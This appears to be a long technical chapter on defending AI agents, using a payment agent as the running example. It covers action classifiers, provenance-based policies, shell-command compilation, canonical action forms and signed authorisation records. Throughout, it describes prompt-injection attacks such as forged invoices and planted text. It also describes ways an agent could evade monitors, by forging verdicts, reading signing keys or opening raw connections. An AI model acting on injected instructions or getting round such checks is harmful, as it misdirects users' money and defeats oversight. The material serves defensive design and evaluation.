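For example, a user asks for a list of unpaid invoices. The main agent is misled by a forged invoice and instructs a subagent to pay 4 credits to the account it names. A classifier attached to the subagent receives a "user message" requesting the payment and a tool call making it. The two match, although no person asked for a payment. The label "user" identifies a position in the conversation, and the software has put the main agent's words there.

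Anthropic runs the classifier when an agent delegates a task, while the real user's messages are still part of the classifier's input, so the classifier can identify a task that was the agent's own idea and refuse it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier also reviews the messages Claude sends to other agents before Claude Code delivers them.

When the subagent finishes, the classifier runs a second check on everything it did, because the subagent may have read something malicious while working. If the classifier finds a problem, the software puts a warning in front of the results and still passes them to the main agent. This can't undo anything the subagent has done, but it may stop the main agent from relying on corrupted results.

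Another solution would be to send the user's original request along with the delegated task and label each with its author. A check on the subagent could then compare the payment with the request for a list.

### Facts about the environment

Some actions cannot be judged from the request and the call alone. Uploading code to a shared repository is routine if the repository is private but may leak company secrets if it is public, and the command can be the same in both cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that risky actions may get through when the system lacks this kind of context.

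A pilot with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gives some idea of how much such facts help. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Apollo spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks that had succeeded and withheld a separate set. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it rules for handling data and more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and what state its files are in. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

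The held-back attacks are the better evidence, since Anthropic could not have adjusted the classifier to fit them. On those attacks, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed but missed about 2% of what the old one had caught, so the extra context introduced some errors. The result doesn't isolate the effect of any single fact, because Anthropic changed several things at once. It also doesn't show how often the classifier would miss dangerous actions in ordinary use, where deliberate attacks are much rarer.

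These additions are consistent with the decision to remove tool results, even though a tool might return the same repository information, because auto mode fetches the information itself. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, auto mode gives the classifier the repository's current status, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of it. A short fact with a few possible values, such as "public" or "private", also leaves little room for text that could persuade the classifier. A list of changed files leaves a bit more, because people and agents choose file names.

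The software doesn't always know whether a repository is public, though. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode assumes that a repository is private unless its address suggests otherwise or the classifier has read evidence that it is public. If the agent runs a command to find out, the classifier doesn't see the answer, because the requests that Claude Code itself sends to it leave out tool results. The user can say in a message that the repository is public. Assuming that a repository is private is the less cautious default for confidential code, so a team with public repositories should describe them in the classifier's settings.

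Auto mode also decides which information to trust based on who could have changed it. By default, it trusts the remote repositories configured when the session started, but not any added or redirected during the session. Otherwise, an agent could make a destination trusted by adding it to the list. The classifier also ignores auto mode settings stored in the project's folder, because a downloaded project or a build script could have put its own permissions there.

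The classifier does read CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that the agent also loads, so a rule such as "never force push" applies to both. But in many projects anyone who can contribute code can also edit this file, so it deserves the same suspicion as the settings. A team could reasonably require a person to review every change to it.

### When the host supplies the facts

Auto mode's developers decide what their classifier receives. In Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open standard that belongs to the Agent Governance Toolkit, this decision falls to the host, the program that runs the agent. The specification defines eight points at which a policy can run, including before and after each tool call. At each one the host passes in a *snapshot* of the situation, and the software arranges the policy's input in five parts:

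- the point in the agent's loop where the check is happening
- the item to judge, such as the arguments of a tool call
- the snapshot, which can include the user's role, earlier tool calls, approvals and the sensitivity of the data that the agent has read
- annotations, which are results from classifiers and other detectors
- the tool's name, clearance and security labels

Keeping the annotations apart from the snapshot lets a policy writer see that a score of 0.03 came from a detector and that the figure of 5 credits spent today came from the host's records. But the format can't prevent a careless host from putting a guess among the records.

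The policy has no memory, so the snapshot has to include everything about the session that the policy's decision depends on. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that can post to Slack, a workplace chat service. Posting a meeting summary is fine, but posting becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. If the host doesn't record that the agent read it, the policy has no basis for blocking the post.

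Microsoft tests that versions of the software in different programming languages return the same verdict for the same snapshot. This makes a policy portable, but a false snapshot will produce the same wrong verdict everywhere. A well-written policy can refuse when the day's spending is missing, but it can't detect that the snapshot lists 5 when the true figure is 8. The team should therefore find out how the host builds each field, and especially whether the agent can write to the source the host reads.

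Google's policy engine receives much more than auto mode's classifier because it also reads the chat history, which makes some rules about provenance possible. In an example from Google Cloud, the engine searches the history for text from incoming email, web pages or uploaded documents. If it finds any, it blocks the agent from loading any package of tools that can send messages.

That rule is sensible, but a language model has to apply it by reading untrusted text, so an attacker can write for the judge as well as for the agent. A smaller risk is losing information by accident. The engine cuts a tool's description at 1,000 characters, an individual action's at 750 and a parameter's at 300, so a warning at the end of a long description may never reach the judge. The engine logs each cut, and somebody should read those logs.

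### Provenance graphs

A system can record provenance without asking a language model to reconstruct it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called FORGE, which builds a graph as the agent works. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an arrow connects one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. For instance, a tool's result depends on the call that produced it, and a model's reply depends on every message in its input.

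Policies are rules in Datalog, a language for querying databases. One of Palumbo and colleagues' examples prevents an agent from leaking private data after it has read a malicious document. In words, the policy is:

- An event is *tainted* if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on a tainted event.
- An event *carries a secret* if it is sensitive input, or if it depends on an event that carries a secret.
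- Deny any action that sends data outside the organisation, is tainted and carries a secret.

The first two rules are recursive, so they follow chains of any length, including chains that pass through several agents. When an agent proposes an action, FORGE suspends the action until the graph contains everything it may depend on. FORGE then evaluates the rules and blocks the action if any rule denies it. The agent receives an explanation, which it can use to try a permitted action instead.

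The arrows deliberately overstate dependence, because a missing arrow could hide an attack, while an unnecessary one may only cause a harmless action to fail. So once the paying agent opens an invoice, the arrows mark everything it does afterwards as dependent on untrusted input, and a rule against tainted payments would block every payment it was built to make. A more useful policy checks each argument of the payment separately. The amount may come from the invoice if the user asked to pay that invoice, but the account number must come from the supplier list.

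Palumbo and colleagues compared these two kinds of policy on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which some tool results contain injected instructions. The agent used GPT-4o. In the runs below, the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results as a basic defence.

| Additional defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
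|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A language model chooses the permitted tools from the user's request | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, blocking consequential actions after any untrusted input | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, with rules for individual actions and arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The broad rule made the agent nearly useless. Rules for individual arguments raised task completion by almost 30 percentage points and let through only slightly more attacks, but the agent still completed far fewer tasks than with no additional defence. The tool filter, which bases its choice on the user's request alone, is a serious competitor because it preserves more of the agent's usefulness, but more than three times as many attacks succeed. GPT-4o is also an old model, and these attacks would probably succeed less often against a newer one, which would reduce the benefit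 of any defence.

FORGE hinders agents less when its rules describe a clear procedure. In one experiment, five agents worked together on questions about drug safety and needed a supervisor's approval before consulting a database of drug labels. They made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none in 15 trials with it. They answered correctly in every trial, though FORGE raised the average trial time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. On simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 74.7% to 81.5%, averaged over three models, though one model did slightly worse.

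Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor, which is Anderson's old requirement, and the facts in the graph are accurate, which the paper calls *faithful observation*. An agent that opens a raw network connection bypasses FORGE's instrumentation, so neither condition holds for what it does over that connection.

### A correct rule and a wrong fact

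Even a mathematical proof that a monitor follows its rules doesn't establish that the facts it relies on are true. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language and a monitor whose core is verified in Lean, the proof language also used for Tether. In its main example, an agent has to send the public parts of a private report to Alice once. The policy requires the text to be the output of a function that removes private fields and the address to come from a particular directory, and it allows at most one attempt.

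The agent refers to the stored address and text by identifiers, and the monitor looks up each value and the call that produced it rather than relying on the agent's description of them. The agent therefore can't submit the private report and claim it is the summary. Each attempt uses up the allowance before the mail tool runs, so the agent can't use a failed attempt to justify another.

An attacker who controls the directory can make it return the attacker's address as Alice's. The monitor then finds that the recipient matches the address in the directory and allows the message, and every proof remains valid. The monitor discards the stored address if a second lookup gives a different answer, so it would detect inconsistent answers but not the same wrong address returned every time.

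The rules can also be incomplete. The monitor enforced each version of the policy correctly, but an early version allowed any public text to go to Alice, even if it didn't come from the report. A rule about the function's output fixed that, but an agent could still pass an attacker's text through the same function, so the input needed a rule too.

The proofs by Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues are useful for checking policy changes. Widening a permission can unexpectedly break a workflow, because an early action may then use up an allowance that a later one needs. On 51 changes that the team wrote as a test, their checks approved all 21 that kept existing workflows intact and none of the 30 that broke one. The paying team could use such a check whenever it changes its limits, but the check would not help if a fraudster had persuaded the bookkeeper to update the printer's account number.

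The Boeing 737 MAX had this weakness in MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, found in its 2019 final report that a sensor miscalibrated during an earlier repair had read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS responded as designed and repeatedly pushed the nose down, although the actual angle was not too steep. The KNKT listed the reliance on a single sensor among the contributing factors.

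According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2020 review, the repaired software compares both sensors and, if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. A disagreement between two sensors shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to trust, so the software leaves the flying to the pilots. Similarly, a payment check can hold a payment when the invoice and the supplier list give different account numbers. The comparison helps only if the sources are independent. If the bookkeeper copies new account numbers from invoices into the list, both will show the fraudster's number.

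### Checking whether a value is plausible

When a monitor has only one source, it can still check whether that source's value is plausible. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tests this with an agent that schedules engine maintenance. A model estimates an engine's remaining operating cycles from sensor readings, and the agent then chooses immediate maintenance, an inspection or no action. An attacker may plant text in a manual that the agent consults, or distort the sensor readings.

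A monitor that checked only provenance and permissions gave no protection against the distorted readings. The agent made a harmful decision in 54% of the attacked cases both with and without the monitor. This is to be expected, since the false estimate came from the proper source by the proper route.

Arunkumar and colleagues instead use the fact that each cycle of use removes one cycle from an engine's remaining life. If the monitor accepted an estimate of fᵢ cycles jᵢ cycles ago, the engine should now have about fᵢ − jᵢ left. In simplified form, the monitor takes the median of these predictions over recent history, A, and refers the case to a person if the new estimate f differs from A by more than a threshold τ. The threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator will tolerate. If past estimates imply 70 remaining cycles and the latest estimate is 20, the monitor will probably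 refer the case.

This check reduced harmful decisions under the sensor attack from 54% to 8%, but it also sent 8% of normal cases to a person. The engine data came from a standard simulation, and the agent used a fairly small open model, Qwen3-14B, so these figures may not carry over to a real factory.

ConfGuard's second check uses a fixed rule to derive the appropriate decision from the estimate, and rejects any other choice by the agent. It reduced successful text attacks from 29% to zero. But when the readings were distorted, using this check alone raised harmful decisions from 54% to 88%. Without it, the agent had often chosen a cautious inspection despite the alarming estimate. The check rejected that choice and instructed the agent to follow the rule, which relied on the same false estimate. With both checks, harmful decisions fell to 12%.

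A patient attacker can also defeat the comparison with history. If each false estimate differs only slightly from the last, the monitor accepts it and adds it to the history, and A gradually moves in the attacker's direction. This could trigger a false alarm on 63.8% of readings from healthy engines. Similarly, a supplier could raise its prices a little every month to get past a check that compares each invoice with the previous few. The team would do better to compare each invoice with the price in a signed contract, which past invoices can't change.

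## Making sure the action that runs is the action that was checked

Reliable inputs and a good detector don't help if the bank makes a different payment from the one that was checked. Suppose the agent's call gives the amount as "4.000". The check reads the point as a decimal point and allows a payment of 4 credits. The bank's software reads it as a thousands separator, as is the convention in some countries, and sends 4,000. Nobody tampered with the message, and no facts changed between the check and the payment. A cap at the bank would catch this error, but it wouldn't catch an account number that the two programs read differently.

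This can happen wherever one program checks a text and a second program parses the same text again before acting on it.

### The semantic gap

Network engineers ran into this problem in the 1990s. An intrusion detection system checks traffic on its way to other machines for signs of attack. In *Insertion, Evasion and Denial of Service* (1998), Ptacek and Newsham argued that the traffic alone doesn't contain enough information to establish what happens on the machines that receive it. Two machines can assemble the same packets into different messages, so the detection system may check a different message from the one the receiving machine assembles.

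Researchers call such a mismatch a *semantic gap*. One component assigns a meaning to some data, and another acts on a different meaning. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2026) describes examples from several fields. A monitor outside a virtual machine reads raw memory, but its rules are about files and processes. In a command injection attack, a web application treats a visitor's input as plain text, and a later program treats it as commands.

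Kim and colleagues focus on cases where the first check works properly. Let Φ be what the check establishes about a message, and R what must be true before the receiver can safely act on it. There is a gap when Φ doesn't imply R. For the payment, Φ might be "the call is well formed and comes from the agent", while R includes "the bank will read the amount as 4 credits".

The review covered 81 security incidents from 2014 to 2025 and excluded six in which the first check was missing or broken. In 59 of the other 75, the attack depended partly on what the accepted message caused the receiver to do. All of these attacks succeeded, so the figure is a poor measure of how common the gap is in ordinary systems. But it suggests that a valid format and signature are weak evidence that a message's meaning is safe.

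### ShellPlan

Shell commands are especially likely to run differently from how they were checked, because the shell's language has many special cases. Typically, a checker parses the command and gives a verdict, and then the agent passes the original text to the shell, which parses it again. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested eight production coding agents in November 2026 and found that every command checker allowed some commands whose effects broke the policy.

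Writing a better parser for the checker would narrow the gap, but there would still be two parsers. Li's remedy, ShellPlan, removes the second one. It handles a command in four steps:

1. Compile the text once. ShellPlan accepts a strict subset of Bash, a widely used shell language, and turns the command into a typed plan. The plan is a tree of individual program runs, each with a fixed program name, arguments, variable settings and files for input and output. If the text contains anything outside the subset, ShellPlan runs none of it and refers the command to a person.
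2. Check the plan. The policy must permit every program in it. For 20 common utilities, the arguments must also match a *positive specification*, which lists the options the utility may receive, the values they may take and the number of files it may be given.
3. Fill in what only becomes known at run time, such as the files that match a pattern, and check the arguments again just before starting each program.
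4. Start the programs directly through the operating system, with each argument as a separate item. No shell receives any part of the text.

The specifications are necessary because a checker can parse a command correctly and still misjudge it. Some programs that people use only to inspect files can also write files or launch other programs with certain options. An early version of ShellPlan without specifications allowed 32 of 55 test cases of this kind. The specifications list permitted options instead of dangerous ones, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

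Li proves two theorems about the design. The first is that ShellPlan executes only the plan it authorised, and that a rejected command starts nothing except a few fixed, harmless queries. The second limits the programs that an approved plan can start and the files it can write. It rests on two assumptions:

- The attacker controls only the text the agent reads and the files in the project folder. The programs and settings outside that folder are trustworthy.
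- The utilities behave as their specifications describe.

Li tested part of the second assumption by trying 1,213 options on the real utilities and found no disagreement about which options take a value. The second theorem doesn't cover programs that run the project's own code, such as test suites. The work also doesn't address approved commands that read confidential files outside the folder.

ShellPlan admitted none of 4,174 active attack cases, meaning commands that really did break the policy when Bash ran them. Li also gave ten models a set of harmful and harmless tasks under different defences:

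| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 of 90 | 93 of 100 | 0 ms |
| A language model judges each command | 6 of 90 | 87 of 100 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 of 90 | 74 of 100 | 1.28 ms |

The zeros are results for the final version. Li's audits of two earlier versions found eight security faults in the first and six in the second, so someone writing a similar compiler from scratch should expect to make mistakes too. Even in the final version, one unusual arrangement of files got past the protection for a repository's internal data when the policy allowed writing.

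The loss of 19 harmless tasks is harder to interpret. In 40 of the 100 runs, the prompt deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, and there was no person to approve the commands that ShellPlan referred for approval. The agents still completed 25 of those 40 by rewriting the command or using another tool. The six strongest models completed 56 of 60 harmless tasks, compared with all 60 without a check. The four smaller models fell from 33 of 40 to 18, apparently because they were worse at finding another way to do the task.

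The share of read-only steps that ShellPlan admits can depend heavily on how an agent writes its commands. In recordings of real coding agents, it admitted 343 of 456 such steps in one collection and none of 108 in another. Every command in the second collection began by changing the working directory, which ShellPlan doesn't support.

The model writes its command for Bash, so ShellPlan has to reproduce Bash's behaviour, and it still doesn't always do so. In one harmless test, ShellPlan printed less text than Bash would have. This broke no rule, but an agent could draw a wrong conclusion from the missing output.

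### A canonical form for tool calls

Structured tool calls can still have these problems, even though their fields are named. In *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, Jing (2026) describes a gate that checks typed actions arriving through two channels. The programs feeding the channels assigned different roles to one field, so the same request got opposite verdicts depending on how it arrived. None of the 313 test cases inherited from an earlier study had revealed this.

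The usual remedy is a *canonical form*, a single agreed representation of an action that every component uses. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes how to produce one. The software extracts the parts of the proposal that affect execution and discards the model's explanation. It then fills in defaults, replaces synonyms with words from a fixed vocabulary and puts the fields in a fixed order. Policies apply only to the result. Because the order is fixed, identical actions produce identical text, so the software can sign a short digest of the action.

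Fatmi requires that all proposals with the same effect end up in the same form. In one of the paper's examples, a call to "deploy" a payments service and a call to "release" it become the same action. But some companies deploy software days before releasing it to customers, and there approval of the deployment would also cover the release. When it is unclear whether two proposals have the same effect, it is safer to keep them separate, because an unnecessary separation usually only adds a check, while a wrong merger can let an unchecked action through.

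In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) apply this caution to each field. Their gateway lists the typed arguments each tool accepts and denies any call that contains others. A call may contain at most one amount and one currency. Before the check, the gateway also makes file paths absolute and, when the tool runs on the gateway's own machine, follows any links to the real file.

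*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires the verdict to cover one "fully materialized" action, with every parameter that affects execution already set. Approval of the user's request or the agent's plan doesn't count, because the agent can still fill in the details differently. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme can't guarantee that the component executing the approved action will do so faithfully, so a team using it for payments, for example, still has to trust the bank.

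### Paying supplier 12

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay supplier 12, and the model proposes a call with the payee "supplier 12". If the check and the bank look up the payee separately, they may use different lists. Supplier 12 is the printer in the team's list but could be a caterer in the bank's list of saved payees. The check would then approve a payment to the printer, and the caterer would receive the money.

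To prevent this, trusted software replaces every reference with a definite value before the decision:

| Field | In the model's call | In the canonical form | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | pay | transfer | Fixed vocabulary |
| Paying account | (missing) | 2001-7730 | The team's settings |
| Receiving account | supplier 12 | 4471-0092 | The supplier list |
| Amount | 4 | 400 | The call, converted to hundredths of a credit |
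| Currency | (missing) | credits | Default for this tool |
| Payment date | (missing) | 2026-12-07 | Default, the current day |
| Memo | Invoice 318 | Invoice 318 | The call, as plain text |

Storing the amount as a whole number of hundredths removes any ambiguity about the decimal point. The decision point now adds 400 to the 500 already in the ledger, compares 900 with the limit of 1,000, and allows the payment. The enforcement point sends the bank the same values that the decision point checked. It mustn't reread the model's original call or look up supplier 12 again, since either would reintroduce a second interpretation.

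The lookup may return several matches or none. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends first limiting the search to records the user may access. The software can then accept a unique match, ask the user to choose if several remain, and stop if there are none.

Asking can be a burden, though. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested five models on 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" when there might be more than one Alex. The models always chose the right tool, but when they had to act without asking, they chose the wrong target in 24% to 26% of runs. Two stricter methods required a well-supported match before acting. One of them acts only if s₁ > τ and s₁ − s₂ > δ, where s₁ is the best candidate's score, s₂ is the runner-up's score, and τ and δ are thresholds.

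Both methods eliminated wrong targets, but the share of tasks completed fell from 74–75% to 26–32%. Some of the questions were necessary because nothing in the task identified the target, but many others concerned cases the models would have got right. For a payment, it is better to have the agent choose an identifier from the supplier list than to score names at all. A canonical form still can't show whether the agent chose the supplier the user meant.

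### What the approver is shown

If the verdict is to ask a person, the text on that person's screen is another version of the action, and it may not match the call that runs. An agent could describe a payment as "4 credits to the printer" while its call contains somebody else's account number. The person would approve a payment to the printer, but the software would send the credits to the other account.

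Kodathala and colleagues cite European rules for remote payments as a precedent. The payer must be able to see the amount and the payee, the approval code must be linked to both, and any change to either invalidates the code. In their own design, the gateway builds an approval card from the canonical form, stores that form, and executes the stored version after approval. If the agent submits different arguments in the meantime, the gateway refuses them.

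The card has to be as strict as the canonical form behind it. It names every recipient in the title, marks unusual characters and keeps the agent's explanation in a collapsed section labelled as untrusted. For supplier 12, the card should show the printer's name, account number 4471-0092 and the amount, 4.00 credits, all taken from the canonical form.

To test the card, Kodathala and colleagues used 15 language models as approvers. The models refused 30% of harmful requests when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when they read the card and none when they read the description. Most of these refusals were due to placeholders in the test material where a real message would have had text; without them the figure would be about 2%. The experiment did not include human approvers, who may skim a card that a model reads in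 full.

The agent's explanation may do more harm than good even when it is labelled. In a simulation of an approver who believes whatever the agent writes, attacks with a false description succeeded 54% of the time, with or without the card. When the software removed the explanation, the rate fell to 5%.

Agent software often fails to ensure that the action it runs is the one that was approved. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent runtimes and could measure this in eight of their approval mechanisms. In four of the eight, another component or a user of the interface could change the action after it was approved.

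A card can describe an action accurately and still omit something the approver needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the approver also needs to know what an action would do in combination with earlier ones. Suppose the user has said not to pay the printer in full before delivery, and the agent pays half of the invoice today and proposes paying the other half tomorrow. Each payment looks acceptable on its own. The card for the second payment should show that it would complete the payment of invoice 318, and the software should work this out from the ledger instead of asking the agent.

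### How strict the form should be

Payments lose little flexibility under a strict form, because nearly every payment fits the same few fields. Shell commands vary far more, and people use the shell because it can do things nobody planned for. ShellPlan doesn't support changing directory or a utility that numbers lines, and these two gaps accounted for 198 of the 221 read-only steps it referred to a person in the real recordings. Supporting both would recover most of the lost flexibility. But each addition requires more code that has to match Bash exactly, and a long series of additions would lead back towards a monitor too large to verify.

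A coding team could use ShellPlan for routine commands and run the rest in an isolated environment such as Tether, which checks commands by their effects instead of their text. It could also replace frequent commands with structured tools that accept only a fixed list of arguments. The paying agent only needs to look up suppliers, read invoices and make transfers, so a team that provides a tool for each can remove the shell altogether.

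## How the enforcement point knows a verdict is genuine

Suppose the decision point and the enforcement point run on different machines. The decision point approves a payment in its canonical form, and the enforcement point receives a message containing the word "allow". If that word is enough to release the payment, anyone who can send the enforcement point a message can spend the team's money. Four kinds of false permission could get through:

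- A verdict nobody issued: the agent, or a script it runs, writes the "allow" message itself.
- A genuine verdict reused for another action: the decision point approved 1 credit, and the agent attaches the approval to a request for 4.
- An approval that exists only as text: a line in an invoice or a chat claims that the finance director has agreed.
- A safety label written by the party it describes: the supplier of a payment tool labels it harmless, and the software skips the check.

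A digital signature can stop the forged verdict and, if it covers the right details, the reused one. It can't stop the other two, because an uncompromised decision point could still base a wrong verdict on the text or the label and then sign it.

### The signed authorisation record

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The private key creates signatures, and the public key can only check them. The decision point keeps the private key and attaches a signed record to every allow verdict. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, lists what such a record can contain, including a version number that changes whenever the agent's authority changes. Fatmi's Faramesh uses the version of the policy instead. For a deposit of 1 credit to the printer, the record might look like this:

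| Field | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The paying agent | Another agent uses the record |
| Action | Transfer | The agent uses it to set up a standing order |
| Resource | Account 4471-0092 | The money goes to a different account |
| Digest of the parameters | 7c1e… | The agent changes the amount |
| Expiry | 7 December 2026, 14:05 | The agent keeps the record and uses it months later |
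| Policy version | 12 | The record outlives the rule that justified it |
| One-time number | 58210937 | The agent submits the record twice |

The digest comes from a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string. Changing the amount changes the string, and for a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. Write H for the hash function, C for the parameters in canonical form and n for the one-time number. The decision point then computes:

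- d = H(C)
- m = (actor, action, resource, d, expiry, policy version, n)
- s = Sign(private key, m)

It sends m and s with the verdict. The enforcement point then makes these checks in order:

1. Check that Verify(public key, m, s) is true, using a public key from its own configuration. A key that arrives with the record is worthless, because a forger could supply a matching pair.
2. Compare the actor with the authenticated sender of the request, and the action and resource with the call.
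3. Compute the digest again from the values that will go to the bank, and compare it with d.
4. Check that the record has not expired and that the policy version is current.
5. Refuse the call if the one-time number is already on the list of used numbers, and otherwise add it. This has to be a single indivisible step, or two copies of the record that arrive together could both pass.
6. Send the bank exactly the values from step 3.

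It makes sense for the enforcement point to use up the one-time number only after comparing the digests. Otherwise, an attacker could make a valid record unusable by submitting it with the wrong amount.

The system in *Before the Tool Call* (2026) instead signs the log entry for each decision and relies on the agent platform to make sure that only allowed calls run. That is enough when one trusted program both decides and enforces, but when the verdict crosses a trust boundary, the enforcement point needs a signature it can check before acting.

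### An approval for 1 credit and a request for 4

The user approves the deposit of 1 credit, so the parameters contain the amount 100, in hundredths of a credit. The decision point computes the digest 7c1e… and signs the record. The agent then reads an invoice with hidden instructions, requests 4 credits for the same account, and attaches the same record.

The signature is valid, and the actor, action and account all match. But the amount going to the bank is now 400, and the digest of the new parameters is, say, b90a…. This doesn't match the 7c1e… in the record, so the enforcement point refuses the payment. If the agent writes b90a… into the record, the signature no longer matches, and the agent would need the private key to produce a valid one.

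The agent can still ask for a new verdict. Shajari specifies that a mismatch never updates the old record and that the changed request must go through the whole authorisation again. The decision point may well approve it, since 5 + 4 is within the daily limit. The signature only ensures that the larger payment gets its own decision.

### What the two systems have tested

Fatmi used a single workstation to test a tool that was supposed to run only when it received a signed record. None of 10,000 direct calls without a record succeeded, nor did any of 10,000 attempts to use an old record for a new action. The tool also rejected all 50,000 records that named an outdated policy.

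Fatmi also reports a *coverage* of 0.9987 during the bypass tests, which is hard to reconcile with these zeros. The paper defines coverage as one minus the share of execution attempts that ran without a valid record, which taken literally means that about 13 attempts in 10,000 ran without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to test calls that never received a record, so the measure may count attempts instead of executions. None of the listed attacks involves a stolen key. The signing step in the paper's worked example is a placeholder, so the tests are better evidence for the sequence of checks than for the cryptography.

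Shajari's prototype, a simulated trading system, implements much less of the record. Its orders carry the version number of the agent's authority, but the general signed record and the digest exist only in the design. In one test, the software authorised an order under version 1, and then a change in conditions reduced the agent's authority and raised the version to 2. The local gateway refused the old order before it reached the simulated broker. This is useful evidence that version checking works, but it doesn't test whether the system would detect a forged record or a changed amount.

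### One approval, two payments

A one-time number prevents the agent from using the same record twice, but not from obtaining a second record for the same approval. Suppose the bank pays the printer and its reply gets lost. The agent treats the payment as failed and requests approval again. If the decision point stores only the numbers it has issued, it may sign a new record with a new number, which would pass every check and lead the bank to pay the printer twice.

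In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this *semantic replay*. They gave agents from three model families 282 risky actions and made the outcome of each uncertain. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% when the confirmation got lost and 46% after a timeout. These rates would be much lower in ordinary use, where most actions return a clear result. But semantic replay can happen without an attacker, and an issuer that tracked only its one-time tokens supplied a new one for every repeated request. An existing scheme that ties each token to one exact operation had the same weakness.

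Their remedy, CapLease, keeps a permanent ledger entry for each approval. The entry records the action, the approval event and a budget b, the number of times the action may happen. It works roughly as follows for a single payment:

1. When the agent asks for authorisation, the ledger looks for an entry with the same action and approval. If there is one, the agent gets that entry back instead of a new one.
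2. Before calling the bank, the software changes the entry from *issued* to *prepared*. Only one request can make this change. The software also derives a fixed key from the entry.
3. The software sends the key with the payment. If the reply gets lost, it tries again with the same key, and the bank returns the earlier result instead of paying again.
4. When the bank's receipt arrives, the software marks the entry as *committed*.

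Therefore, payments made ≤ payments admitted ≤ authorisations issued ≤ b. The first inequality holds only if the bank recognises a repeated key. Xu and colleagues ran 12,000 tests in which they killed and restarted the software at various points, and found duplicate effects only when the receiving service did not recognise keys. The ledger steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

The ledger, rather than the signed record, provides the protection. A version that kept everything on a server and gave the agent only an authenticated reference to the entry did equally well. A team whose enforcement point can always reach the decision point could therefore look up each verdict and omit the full signed record. The record is more useful when the two points belong to different systems, because the enforcement point can read the exact terms of the approval directly from it.

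Fatmi prevents duplicates by marking the digest of each action as used. In a test with a million identical requests from 64 parallel workers, no action ran twice. But this method can mistake a deliberate second action for a retry. If the team wants to send the printer 4 credits twice in one day with the same memo, the second payment has the same digest, and the software blocks it unless the policy allows repeats. Conversely, if the canonical form fills in today's date and the agent retries just after midnight, the digest changes and the software treats the retry as a new payment. Counting approvals avoids both errors, as long as retrying an approval request doesn't count as a new approval.

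### Who can use the private key

If the agent's process can sign records, there is no longer a trust boundary. A misled agent with a shell tool could read the private key from a file and approve its own payments with valid signatures. Hiding the file isn't enough if the agent can call a service that signs whatever it receives. The service that holds the key has to make the decision itself, from inputs the agent can't change.

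The agent can safely carry a signed record to the enforcement point, since it can't alter the record without breaking the signature. But it must not be able to replace the public key there with its own. Some systems use one shared secret instead of a key pair. This is simpler, but any component that can check a record can also forge one, so the secret needs the same protection everywhere.

The bank password matters as much as the signing key, because an agent with the password can bypass the enforcement point. Fatmi suggests issuing credentials only after an allow verdict and limiting them to the approved action. Faramesh can also run as a library inside the agent's own program, but Fatmi notes that this arrangement assumes the host is sound. That is a poor assumption for a payment agent with a shell.

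*aiAuthZ* (2026) moves authorisation off the agent's machine and keeps the credentials there too, in a separate broker. The design still depends on a hook in the agent's software to send each call for checking, and a fully compromised agent program can bypass that hook. Keeping the credentials elsewhere limits what the compromised program can do, but it could still damage anything that doesn't require them, such as local files.

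### What a signature does not prove

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed these exact fields, but not that the ledger or the detector was correct.

Authenticating a record gives almost no protection when the facts behind it are wrong. Xu and colleagues showed this by corrupting one trusted fact at a time in 9,584 security test cases. With uncorrupted inputs, no unsafe action ran. When the software wrongly listed tools with side effects as read-only, 97.1% of the cases ended in an unsafe action. When it treated outside content as if it had the user's authority, 94.1% did. Leaving out the organisation's policy caused failures in only 1.5%, probably because few of the cases depended on it. The cases were attacks, so these percentages don't predict failures in normal work.

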